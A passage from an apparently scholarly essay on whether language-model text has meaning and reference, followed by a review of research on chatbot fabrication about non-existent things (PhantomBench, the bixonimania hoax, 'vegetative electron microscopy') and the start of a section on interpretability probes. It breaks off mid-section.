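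Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why the text seems to have content. They say that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote it and choose the most useful reading, which gives the text only "ersatz meaning". This may explain how people learn from chatbots, but it makes complaints about chatbots hard to understand. In 2025 ChatGPT praised some essays by Amanda Guinzburg and quoted lines that she had never written. Stone and Stojnić observe that anyone who objects to this is treating the text as false. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the text was not false, and Guinzburg was objecting to something in her own pretence.

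### Could words get their content from other words?

In an earlier argument for scepticism, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very clever octopus that eavesdrops on people on land. It learns to imitate their talk about coconuts perfectly, but it has never come across a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what "coconut" means.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that many words, such as "perpetual motion machine", have content without referring to anything. They suggest that a concept gets its content from its connections with other concepts, and that a model can learn these connections from text. This would explain how empty concepts can have content, since the concept of phlogiston is connected with those of burning, metals and charcoal whether or not phlogiston exists.

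Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of connections does not determine what it is a pattern of. We can infer "A and B" from A together with B, and this rule is often supposed to give "and" its meaning. But an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltages in place of truth and falsehood, and the circuit is not about anything. So the rules for "and" can give it content only if the sentences it joins already have some. This is a good objection to the view that all content comes from connections, though it applies to people's concepts as much as to a model's. Connections might still give content to "phlogiston" if "burning" and "metal" get theirs in another way.

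### Inheriting a reference

Externalists hold that people can refer to a thing without having met it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine somebody whose only information about Peano is the false claim that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel in fact proved. Someone who repeats the claim still says something false about Peano, because the name came from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model could refer to things in the same way, since its training text consists of words that people have used to refer to them.

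Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that deference can't replace intention, because deferring itself involves an intention. Kripke held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as those they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor.

This is the objection that Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to meet. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, at least of the sort we have, and asks only whether the words in their text refer. The argument goes roughly like this:

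1. A name refers to something if its use goes back, through people who passed it on, to an occasion when somebody gave it to that thing.
2. Each new user must continue the existing practice instead of starting another. People ensure this by intending to, since they are free to do otherwise.
3. Engineers design language models to use words as the training text does, and a model cannot choose to name an aardvark.
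4. So the design does what the intention was for, and the names in a model's text keep their reference.

Koch extends this to words for kinds, such as "water". Green doubts the third step, because models use lists of numbers based on statistics, which is not obviously how people use words, and because they can't see a beach ball and call it red. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that the claim was about what engineers build models to do, not about how the models do it. Koch adds that a person who could not apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name. Both replies seem right. Green also objects that an argument about names and kinds does not cover words such as "every" and "if", and this objection is harder to answer.

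Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* raises a more serious objection. Wheeler argues that training extracts the probabilities of word sequences and does not treat the text as sentences that people wrote about things. Someone could similarly count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without considering what Kant was trying to say. Wheeler partly relies on ChatGPT's descriptions of its own workings, which are not good evidence, but the point about training doesn't depend on them. Koch can answer that a photocopier doesn't treat a page as sentences either, and its copies still have content. But a photocopier keeps the sentences intact, while a model takes them apart and builds new ones.

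Green proposes a simpler argument, based on J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act. To perform a phatic act is to utter words as words of a certain language with a certain grammar. Someone could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and the sentence would still mean that the dog barks. Dust that settled in the same pattern would not contain words, because grammar played no part in forming the pattern. Models are very sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual content.

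Koch objects that a phatic act requires an intention to produce words of the language. If a competent speaker coughs and happens to make a sound just like "go", the speaker has not said "go". Green can agree about this case, because grammar had nothing to do with the cough. A better reason for doubt is that a grammatical sentence may not make sense. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical, and every word in it has a meaning, but it is hard to see what would make it true.

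### What the machine is for

Wheeler thinks a model's text has content because of what its designers intended. A thermostat has no intentions, but when it displays the correct temperature it displays a truth, because somebody designed it to do that. Wheeler also imagines a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, even though nobody at the bank had either in mind. ChatGPT's designers likewise built it to produce true and relevant answers, and they mostly succeeded. On this view, if lightning accidentally created an exact duplicate of ChatGPT, the duplicate's text would be neither true nor false.

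The difficulty is that chatbots differ from thermostats in how much their designers decide. The designers of a program that turns weather data into forecasts decide which phrase will report which reading. But as Stone and Stojnić point out, nobody decided what ChatGPT would use "that essay" to refer to in a particular conversation. Wheeler could say that a general intention is enough, such as the intention that the words mean what they mean in English. This is plausible, but the words then get their meaning mainly from English, and we still need to know why a model's text counts as English.

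Another difficulty is that identical models could be built for different purposes. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds an identical one to chat with customers. It would be odd if "Paris is in France" had content only when the second team's model produced it.

Grindrod also appeals to purposes, but of words rather than machines. Ruth Millikan explains what a thing is for by its history. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts, by pumping blood, helped animals survive and have offspring with hearts. Similarly, people kept using the word "dog" because it helped them communicate about dogs. New uses that derive from those earlier ones, which can include uses in a model's text, have the same function.

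Grindrod reaches the same conclusion from Evans's account of naming practices, in which consumers of a name depend on producers who knew its bearer. On either theory, new uses of words can rely on an existing language, so it would be a mistake to require a model to have whatever gives thoughts their content in the first place.

But a parrot that has learned to squawk "Aristotle" also got the word from people who use it as a name, and we may doubt that the parrot has joined their practice. Grindrod needs a way to distinguish the model from the parrot. The best candidate is that the model uses the name in sentences where it makes sense, and varies those sentences to suit the question.

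### Saying what nobody meant

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as a conflict between three claims: (1) chatbots' text has content, (2) text has content only if whatever produced it intended to communicate something, and (3) chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third because they believe ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Stone and Stojnić reject the second, arguing that it is false even of people.

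Their evidence comes from cases where people communicate something they didn't intend. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The contestant did not intend to use the word "rats," but the sentence is still false rather than meaningless, and the contestant loses the point. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a schoolchild but accidentally sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

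On their view, which word someone has uttered depends on which item the brain's language system selected, and on whether that item traces back through other speakers to when the word was coined. The selection is automatic and sometimes goes wrong. Training gives a model items that trace back to the same coinages, and the model selects among them when it produces text. So its words have their ordinary content, and we don't need a new theory of language.

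We might object that slips are exceptions because the contestant was deliberately speaking English. Perhaps "rats" has its English meaning because of that general intention, which a chatbot lacks. The examples don't rule this out, but they show that an intention to use a particular word is unnecessary, and a general intention to speak English seems a strange thing to require of a small child. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of Sita doesn't help decide this. Stone and Stojnić can agree that she said something false, because her brain selected the word for the animal.

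Pronouns are harder. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" can mean that Liz poked Phil in return, or that she too picked on Stanley. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle whom "him" refers to once we know how the two halves are connected. For example, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" sounds like a mistake, even though it is obvious whom the speaker has in mind. If the speaker's intentions were enough to settle the reference, the sentence ought to sound fine. But when a chatbot produces the sentence about Phil, it may be unclear what could make one connection between its halves the right one. If nothing does, then "him" refers to nobody in particular, though "Phil tickled Stanley" could still have content.

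### Libraries and photocopiers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that language models are a cultural technology, like a printing press or a library, which passes on what people have already thought and adds no thoughts of its own. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this into a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any content in their text must be derived content. This is harder to accept for models than for a library, because an author once wrote every sentence in a library, while models produce sentences that nobody has written before.

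Lederman and Mahowald begin with much simpler machines to see how a new sentence could have derived content. In one example, a machine picks single words at random from a collection of books and copies them out. Each "Shakespeare" it produces refers to the poet, just as the name on a photocopy does. But if the machine happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole has no content, because the words are in that order only by chance.

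A machine could take a sentence from a book and replace each name with another name at random. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, so it has content, though perhaps nobody has ever thought it. Its words and structure both come from books.

A language model doesn't take its structure from any one sentence, but Lederman and Mahowald propose that its text inherits a more general feature of the training data, which they call intelligibility. A sentence is intelligible in English if somebody could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Their rough test for inheriting a feature is that a model trained on text with the feature should reliably produce text that has it, and a model trained on text without the feature should reliably produce text that lacks it. Models seem to pass, since they nearly always produce intelligible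 sentences and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. The proposal also supplies an explanation that Koch's argument lacked of how a process could take sentences apart and still pass on their content.

Being like a photocopy is probably a matter of degree, however. Lederman and Mahowald consider a machine that chooses each word only from the word before. If it produces "Shakespeare wrote plays", they judge that the sentence probably has no content, because nothing connects "Shakespeare" with "plays" except the word between them. A machine that looked back three words would do a little better, and one that looked back thirty would do better still. Large language models are probably enough like a photocopy for their words to have content.

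Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models are not really sensitive to intelligibility. Suppose people spoke English*, a language with the same grammar and word patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on their writing would have exactly the same weights as one trained on English, and would produce the same text. They conclude that models respond only to patterns of words.

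But this argument would also count against photocopies having content, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that they do. A photocopier responds only to light and dark, and it would make exactly the same copies of a page in English*. We would naturally say that a copy of a page in English* means what the page means in English*, and we can say the same about the model's text. The thought experiment shows that the content of a model's text depends on where the training text came from, which externalists already believed.

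Baggio and Murphy deny that words refer to things. On their internalist view, people refer, and words only serve as instructions to a hearer's mind. They also ask what "here" or "us" could refer to in a chatbot's text, since the chatbot is nowhere in particular and belongs to no group. They are probably right that such words are a special problem. But if words never refer, neither do the names in an atlas, so their general view does not distinguish a model's text from a printed page.

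### Marion Starlight

If all the content in a model's text comes from what people have written, the model should not be able to introduce a new name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety, grew increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so it could not have inherited its reference from earlier use.

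They think a second task makes the problem even clearer. A model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe the picture. Robespierre at least appears in the training data under another name, but the parts of the picture did not exist until the model produced them.

A defender of bibliotechnism could look for other people whose intentions might give the new name its reference, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups. The people who rank answers during training are not necessary, because a model without that training could probably do the task well enough. The designers might have built the same model for some other purpose. There might be no user, since a machine that generates random requests could produce the same request by chance. The fourth group is the readers, but readers can also make sense of words that the wind has drawn in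 sand, and those words have no content. Requiring that readers be able to learn something from the text does not help either. If a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain", and made it only on nights before rain, people could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the frogs would not be speaking English.

On Kripke's account, people introduce a new name by intending to use it for a certain thing. So the puzzle would disappear if GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald take this solution as some evidence that models have intentions. They also have some sympathy for the more cautious view that most of a model's text has content but the new names do not.

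Stone and Stojnić think intentions don't matter here either. Suppose a friend plays the same game and produces the same text, but was trying to describe another politician of the time, Paul Barras, and misremembered the facts. They hold that the text is still about Robespierre. This is doubtful, because the friend could reasonably protest, "No, it was Barras, I just got him wrong," much as people can say false things about Jonah.

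But this doubt arises only because the friend had somebody in mind. If a model has no intentions, there is no intended referent to conflict with the description in the text. Le Verrier introduced "Vulcan" for whatever was disturbing Mercury, and readers of his paper could tell what would count as finding it without knowing what else he had in mind. The text about Marion Starlight likewise gives a description in ordinary words, and if those words have derived content, they set a condition that Robespierre meets and most people do not. The names for parts of a picture could get their reference from descriptions such as "the circle at the top". Kripke would say that somebody still has to adopt the description to fix the reference. Stone and Stojnić can answer that the conventions for introducing names already do this. If they are right, new names are much weaker evidence for intentions than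 Lederman and Mahowald suppose.

### Does a chatbot have beliefs?

Interpretationism, a theory of belief and intention that Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, gives Lederman and Mahowald another reason to take intentions in models seriously. According to this theory, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation in this sense makes accurate predictions, covers many different situations, and is easy to use.

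Gravity explains an apple's fall much better than a desire to reach the ground does, so the apple has no desires. Saying that it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing unless we can say independently when apples want things. We could in principle use physics to predict that a friend will buy a coffee, but nobody could do the calculation. Supposing that the friend wants coffee is far easier, and it also predicts that the friend will stop wanting it after several cups.

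Suppose someone tells a chatbot that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The chatbot might reply that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of this reply would involve billions of weights. It is much simpler to say the model believes Lu is a professor and knows roughly what professors do. If it adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about everything contradicted one another, the hypothesis that it has beliefs would be useless, and interpretationists would say it had none. They can therefore accept that models more consistent than GPT-4 have a better claim to beliefs than GPT-4 had.

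This avoids what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that because engineers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it can do. We cannot work out everything a system does from how it was trained.

Interpretationism has a well-known difficulty, though. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one. It would be much easier to predict its replies by crediting it with beliefs than by searching the list, so interpretationists seem committed to saying that it has them. Most people find this hard to believe. Language models are not machines of this kind, since they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But this difference lies in their inner workings, so anyone who relies on it has accepted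 that behaviour alone does not determine whether something has beliefs.

Even if interpretationism is correct, the beliefs it attributes to models are modest. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism does not require a believer to be conscious, and that on many theories spiders and fish have beliefs too. Pitt, who holds that conscious thinking is an experience, could accept that mentioning Lu's professorship helps predict the chatbot's replies and still deny that the chatbot has ever had a conscious thought about Lu. If Lu teaches somewhere else, the sentence "Lu teaches at Harvard" is false whether or not the chatbot has had such a thought.

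## What do language models say about things that do not exist?

A chatbot can invent a detail about someone who may exist, for example by adding without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard. Chatbots also describe diseases and battles that never existed. The technical literature calls both kinds of error hallucination, a word already used for experiences like that of the woman who seemed to see a small green man. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40% of researchers in one study preferred the word "fabrication". A fabrication is an unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The model could instead have abstained by declining to answer or replying that it knows of no such thing.

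### Making up 62,411 names

To measure how often models abstain, researchers need names that sound real but refer to nothing. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made such names from parts of real ones, which they took from 17 collections of medical, scientific and legal terms and of names for events, places and creative works. To make a new term, they first joined the beginning of one word to the end of another, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". They then replaced half the words in a real term with real or blended words, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, they attached a common pattern to a rarer word from the same collection, as in "Battle for Wagner".

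Some of the invented names are plausible, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", but "Hama Battle of Fort" is an unlikely name for a battle. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample and found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but they found the invented names of events and works noticeably less specific than real ones.

This method produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents with more than 2.6 trillion tokens, and discarded the 31,001 that occurred at least once. They also dropped some names so that no pattern appeared too often. That left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names, or 62,411 in total.

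Jung and Gonen then asked models four sorts of question. One was "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" The other three were about what X means, when it originated and where it was discovered, and all assume that X exists. Six widely used models of modest size answered questions about the whole collection, and another 17 answered questions about parts of it. Jung and Gonen used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide which answers were abstentions. On a sample of 120 answers, it agreed with four human judges about as well as they agreed with one another. It was also one of the 23 models tested, so it classified its own answers. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that were not abstentions.

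### Denying that a thing exists and explaining what it means

The six models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether a thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Even if the models explained every invented name they had accepted as real, that would account for only 16.2 of the 33.4 points. So in at least 17.2% of cases, on average, a model declined to confirm that something existed but explained what it was when the question presupposed its existence.

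People make a similar mistake. Kim and colleagues mention a well-known example in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. The researchers call a model's error a semantic illusion if rephrasing the question gets a correct answer, and a confabulation if no rephrasing does. "Does it exist?" is not a rephrasing of "What does it mean?", so the gap in PhantomBench doesn't settle which kind of error these are, but it suggests that models could have avoided many of them.

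Jung and Gonen think that models fabricate more when a question presupposes that the thing exists. That can't be the whole explanation, because asking when a term originated also presupposes that the term exists. The table shows how often each of five models failed to abstain, as a percentage of its answers about invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
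|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 33.2 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash gave dates for invented terms about as rarely as it confirmed that they existed, and Llama gave them far more rarely. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning allows a wider range of plausible answers than a question about a date. The words in a term also give a model clues to its meaning but not to its date. The scoring may also matter, because a model that replies that a term has no particular date of origin counts as abstaining, even though it has treated the term as real.

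The models differed widely around these averages. Over all four questions, Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain 73.3% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. Without Gemma 3, the average for questions about meaning would fall from 33.4% to about 23%. Llama's low rate partly reflects general caution, since the models that abstained most about invented things also tended to abstain more about familiar real ones.

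Larger models did not always do better. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, failure rates mostly fell as the models grew to 14 billion weights, then rose at 32 billion. Training on specialised texts had mixed effects. A medical version of a small Gemma model failed to abstain on invented medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general version, but the medical and legal versions of Mistral did worse than the original.

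Models that write out their reasoning before answering were good at denying that things existed but bad at the other questions. GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, confirmed the existence of only 4% of the invented terms but explained the meaning of 55%. With a higher reasoning setting, it explained 41%. But at that setting it ran out of space before finishing about a fifth of its answers, and Jung and Gonen left these out, so it is hard to tell whether the extra reasoning helped.

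The newest models in the test were Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse on seven of the eight comparisons, which cover four questions about terms and four about events and works. For example, when asked what the names of events and works meant, it failed to abstain 30.8% of the time, compared with 18.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Is it wrong to explain "levamisole dermatitis"?

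Jung and Gonen define any information about a non-existent thing as a fabrication. This is reasonable when a model gives the date of a train crash that never happened, but less reasonable when it explains "levamisole dermatitis", one of their invented medical terms. Levamisole, a drug against parasitic worms, can cause skin reactions, and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. Anyone who knows this can work out what the phrase would mean, as with "golden mountain". A model that answers "inflammation of the skin caused by levamisole" has explained the phrase correctly, and some patients may even have the condition.

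If the model goes on to say who first described the condition and how many people have it, it is fabricating. The score does not distinguish these two answers. But an answer saying that the phrase seems to combine the name of a drug with a word for inflammation, and might mean a reaction to the drug, would have counted as an abstention. So some of the gap between the questions about existence and about meaning may come from models that understood a new phrase and didn't hedge. This can't explain most of what Gemma 3 did, since it answered questions about where a thing came from almost as often as questions about what it meant.

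Something can also exist without its name occurring in Dolma, which contains nothing later than 2023. One of the invented holidays is "Octave of Florian". An octave in the church calendar is the eight days that begin with a feast, and Florian is a saint, so some parish may well have kept one. Jung and Gonen checked 2,260 of their names to see how much this matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to Google Search, classified 104 of them as real. In a separate check, 156 turned up in Dolma in a slightly different form. Leaving out either group hardly changed the results, so such mistakes probably don't affect the comparison between models much.

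*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a test in which models are asked to write code using software packages that nobody has published, such as "serde_ultra". Such a package is available only if somebody has put it in a public registry, so checking the registry settles whether it exists. No register of film festivals or skin diseases is as complete, so whether one of them exists can't be settled as firmly.

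Sometimes a model replaces the thing in the question with something else without saying so. One model, asked about "deathinducing excitation", described the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins that helps to kill cells. Everything in such an answer could be true, but the user will probably take it as describing "deathinducing excitation". In a milder case, a model treats "constantflow element" as a misspelling of "constant flow element", which seems sensible. Jung and Gonen estimate that counting every close match of this milder sort as an abstention would lower the overall rate by less than half a percentage point. They have no reliable estimate for the more misleading sort.

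Abstentions can contain fabrications too. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. In 11 of these, at least one claim was false or about something that did not exist. Asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, the model Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-known event of that name. It then claimed that a train derailment near Atlanta airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

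Kim and colleagues argue that researchers should count confident errors separately from answers that express uncertainty, because a confident error gives the reader no reason to check it. They surveyed 24 researchers who had published on the subject. All but one agreed, but only four said they had done so in their own work. PhantomBench separates the two better than most, but it gives each answer a single verdict, which can't show that Qwen was suitably doubtful about the crash and overconfident about the derailment.

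### Obscure things and invented things

Jung and Gonen argue that models treat invented things much as they treat obscure real ones, such as a rare disease, so the results are useful even though few people will ever ask a chatbot about entermolecule chemistry. They compared how often models abstained on the invented names with how often they abstained on real names that occur at most 15 times in Dolma, and on real names that occur at least 500 times, across all 64 combinations of eight models, four questions and two sets of names. The abstention rates for invented and rare things had a correlation of 0.777, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in step. The correlation between invented and common things was only 0.306.

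Models also abstained in similar ways about invented and rare things. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five kinds, such as admitting ignorance, suggesting a misspelling, and guessing from the parts of a phrase. For each model, they measured how much the mix of kinds differed between invented, rare and common things, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median difference between invented and rare things was 0.09, whereas both differed from common things by more than 0.4.

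This is what we would expect if models are like Evans's consumers, who know a name only through what other people say. Someone who has rarely come across a name has little evidence about whether it names something obscure or nothing at all. But the comparison measures how often models abstain, not how often they are wrong. A model's answer about a small real festival may be right, while an answer that treats an invented festival as real can't be. So the results suggest which models will be cautious about rare diseases, but not how accurate their answers will be.

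### Newer models and web search

PhantomBench includes no Claude models, and GPT-OSS 20B is its only model from OpenAI. Another benchmark, BullshitBench, covers more of the leading chatbots but tests them on something slightly different, 100 questions that make no sense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until late 2025 every model on it accepted nonsense at least half the time. Then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and later its Claude Opus, began to object more than 70% of the time.

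According to Arena, which compares language models, extended reasoning made most other companies' models worse at noticing nonsense. Arena concludes that developers can train models to reject bad questions, and that models don't gain this ability simply by being larger. That fits the PhantomBench results on size and reasoning. But to object to a confused question, a model must notice that the question doesn't make sense, and "When was the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival first held?" does make sense. Claude's improvement on one test is therefore only modest evidence about how it would do on the other.

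Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed, without giving figures, that searching often led chatbots to decline to answer questions about invented things, probably because the search found nothing. They point out that privacy or security concerns may prevent hospitals and other organisations from allowing searches. If a search finds only a few pages about something rare, the model may still fabricate the rest. Searching also helps with an invented thing only as long as nobody has written about it.

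### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to show students how information gets into language models. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues published two blog posts and two preprints about it. Preprints are papers that researchers post online before peer review.

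The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), reports that the disease affects about one person in 90,000 and that a computer program can detect it with 92% accuracy. The next sentence calls this impressive because "this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory on the USS Enterprise. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes an experiment on "fifty made-up individuals" and credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". A subtler clue is that the "blue light" in both papers has wavelengths from 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. Another is that the second paper sorts its participants into skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

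Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that did not name the disease. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after the user had ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

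Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a demonstration of how text gets into training data. But the first preprint did not appear until 26 April 2024, and companies usually take months to train and release a model. Copilot probably found the blog posts or the preprint by searching the web. If so, its answer shows that it judged its sources poorly, but we can infer little from it about what Copilot had learned in training.

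People were fooled too. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, reported on 250 patients in India with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles round the eyes. Discussing the effects of screens, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and added that research on the mechanism was under way. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the disease look more credible to language models, because the article was in a peer-reviewed journal. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. The journal withdrew the article in March 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives three irrelevant references, one to a fictitious disease, as the reason and records that the authors disagreed.

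Osmanovic Thunström knew that the disease did not exist, as Conan Doyle knew that Sherlock Holmes did not. Banchhor and colleagues were not pretending, so they were more like someone who writes to Holmes for help. Their claims about the disease still seem false rather than meaningless. The preprints describe the disease by its main sign and its cause, so a doctor could say what it would take for a patient to have it.

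### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" arose by accident. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s, which a journal had printed in two columns. When somebody digitised the pages, the software read across the gap between the columns. In one of the articles, it joined "vegetative", from a sentence about cell walls, to "electron microscopy", from a sentence on another subject.

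The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of a translation error. Scanning electron microscopy is a common way to make images of very small things, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022, and that investigators now treat it as a sign that a paper may be fraudulent.

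Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had picked up the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. It also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The completions are good evidence that the phrase was in the training data, but a model that continues a passage with it might still deny that the technique exists if a user asked. The researchers also suggest that the phrase may now be a permanent part of AI systems. That seems premature, since later models will also have learned from articles that explain the mistake.

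Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase nonsense. The publisher Elsevier at first disagreed, telling Retraction Watch that it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". This shows how easily a reader can find a meaning for a phrase made of familiar parts. Elsevier's explanation was a poor defence of the paper, which was about cellulose made by bacteria, and the publisher later issued a correction.

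The phrase's meaning may depend on where it came from. When the software ran the two columns together, nobody meant anything by the result. The Iranian authors probably meant scanning electron microscopy, so their mistake resembles that of the quiz contestant who meant "cats" but said "rats". Another publisher, MDPI, corrected one paper by changing "vegetative" to "scanning". An author who copied the phrase from an earlier paper without understanding it would have been relying on somebody else to have meant something by it, as Sperber's schoolboy relies on his teacher.

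### Names that people have used and names that nobody has

PhantomBench covers only names that, as far as Jung and Gonen could tell, nobody had ever used. Its method could not have produced "Vulcan" or "phlogiston", because people have written about both for centuries. Anyone who repeated the search in a newer collection of web pages would probably have to count bixonimania and vegetative electron microscopy as existing.

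Models can go wrong about names nobody has written about in a different way from names that have a history. Nothing has been written about entermolecule chemistry, so a model that describes it has to make up the details, perhaps drawing on the parts of the words. Copilot only had to repeat what a preprint said about bixonimania, so its answer was false but not a fabrication in the sense of an unsupported statement. A patient who found the same preprint and read only the abstract could have made the same mistake.

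The two mistakes also need different remedies. A model can avoid the first by abstaining when it finds nothing about a name. To avoid the second, it has to judge whether what it finds is reliable, which in this case meant noticing a sentence in the middle of a paper. What people write can also correct a model. After journalists reported on the hoax in April 2026, several chatbots began to answer that bixonimania was not a real disease.

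## What happens inside a model when it meets a name for nothing?

A chatbot might describe an invented festival because nothing in its workings distinguishes the festival's name from the name of a real festival. Or its workings might distinguish the two, but with too little effect on the answer. PhantomBench can't show which explanation is right, because Jung and Gonen studied only what models wrote. Other researchers have examined the calculations that lead to an answer.

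### Activations and directions

A network's weights stay the same from one question to the next, but its activations change. These are the numbers in the list that it calculates for each token, which every layer adjusts in turn. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, a list of 2,048 numbers specifies a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions.

A direction in this space is another list of the same length. To measure how far an activation extends in a direction, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the lists had only three numbers, the activation (5, 2, 10) would extend 3 + 0 + 8 = 11 in the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8).

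Researchers can find a direction that stands for something by collecting activations from two groups of texts, such as questions about famous people and questions about invented ones, and training a simple program called a probe to tell them apart. They can also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. They then label each direction, often called a feature, by looking at the texts in which it is active.

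A probe may pick up a difference that has no influence on what the model writes. To find out, researchers change the activation while the model is running:

new activation = old activation + *α* × direction

A positive *α* strengthens the direction and a negative one weakens it. If the answer changes as expected from the label, the direction probably helps produce that answer. Researchers also try random directions for comparison, because any large enough change will disrupt a model.

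### Michael Jordan and Wilson Brown

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate known names from unknown ones in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by subtracting the fraction of unknown names that activated it from the fraction of known names that did. For known names, they chose the feature that scored highest across all four types, and they chose one for unknown names in the same way.

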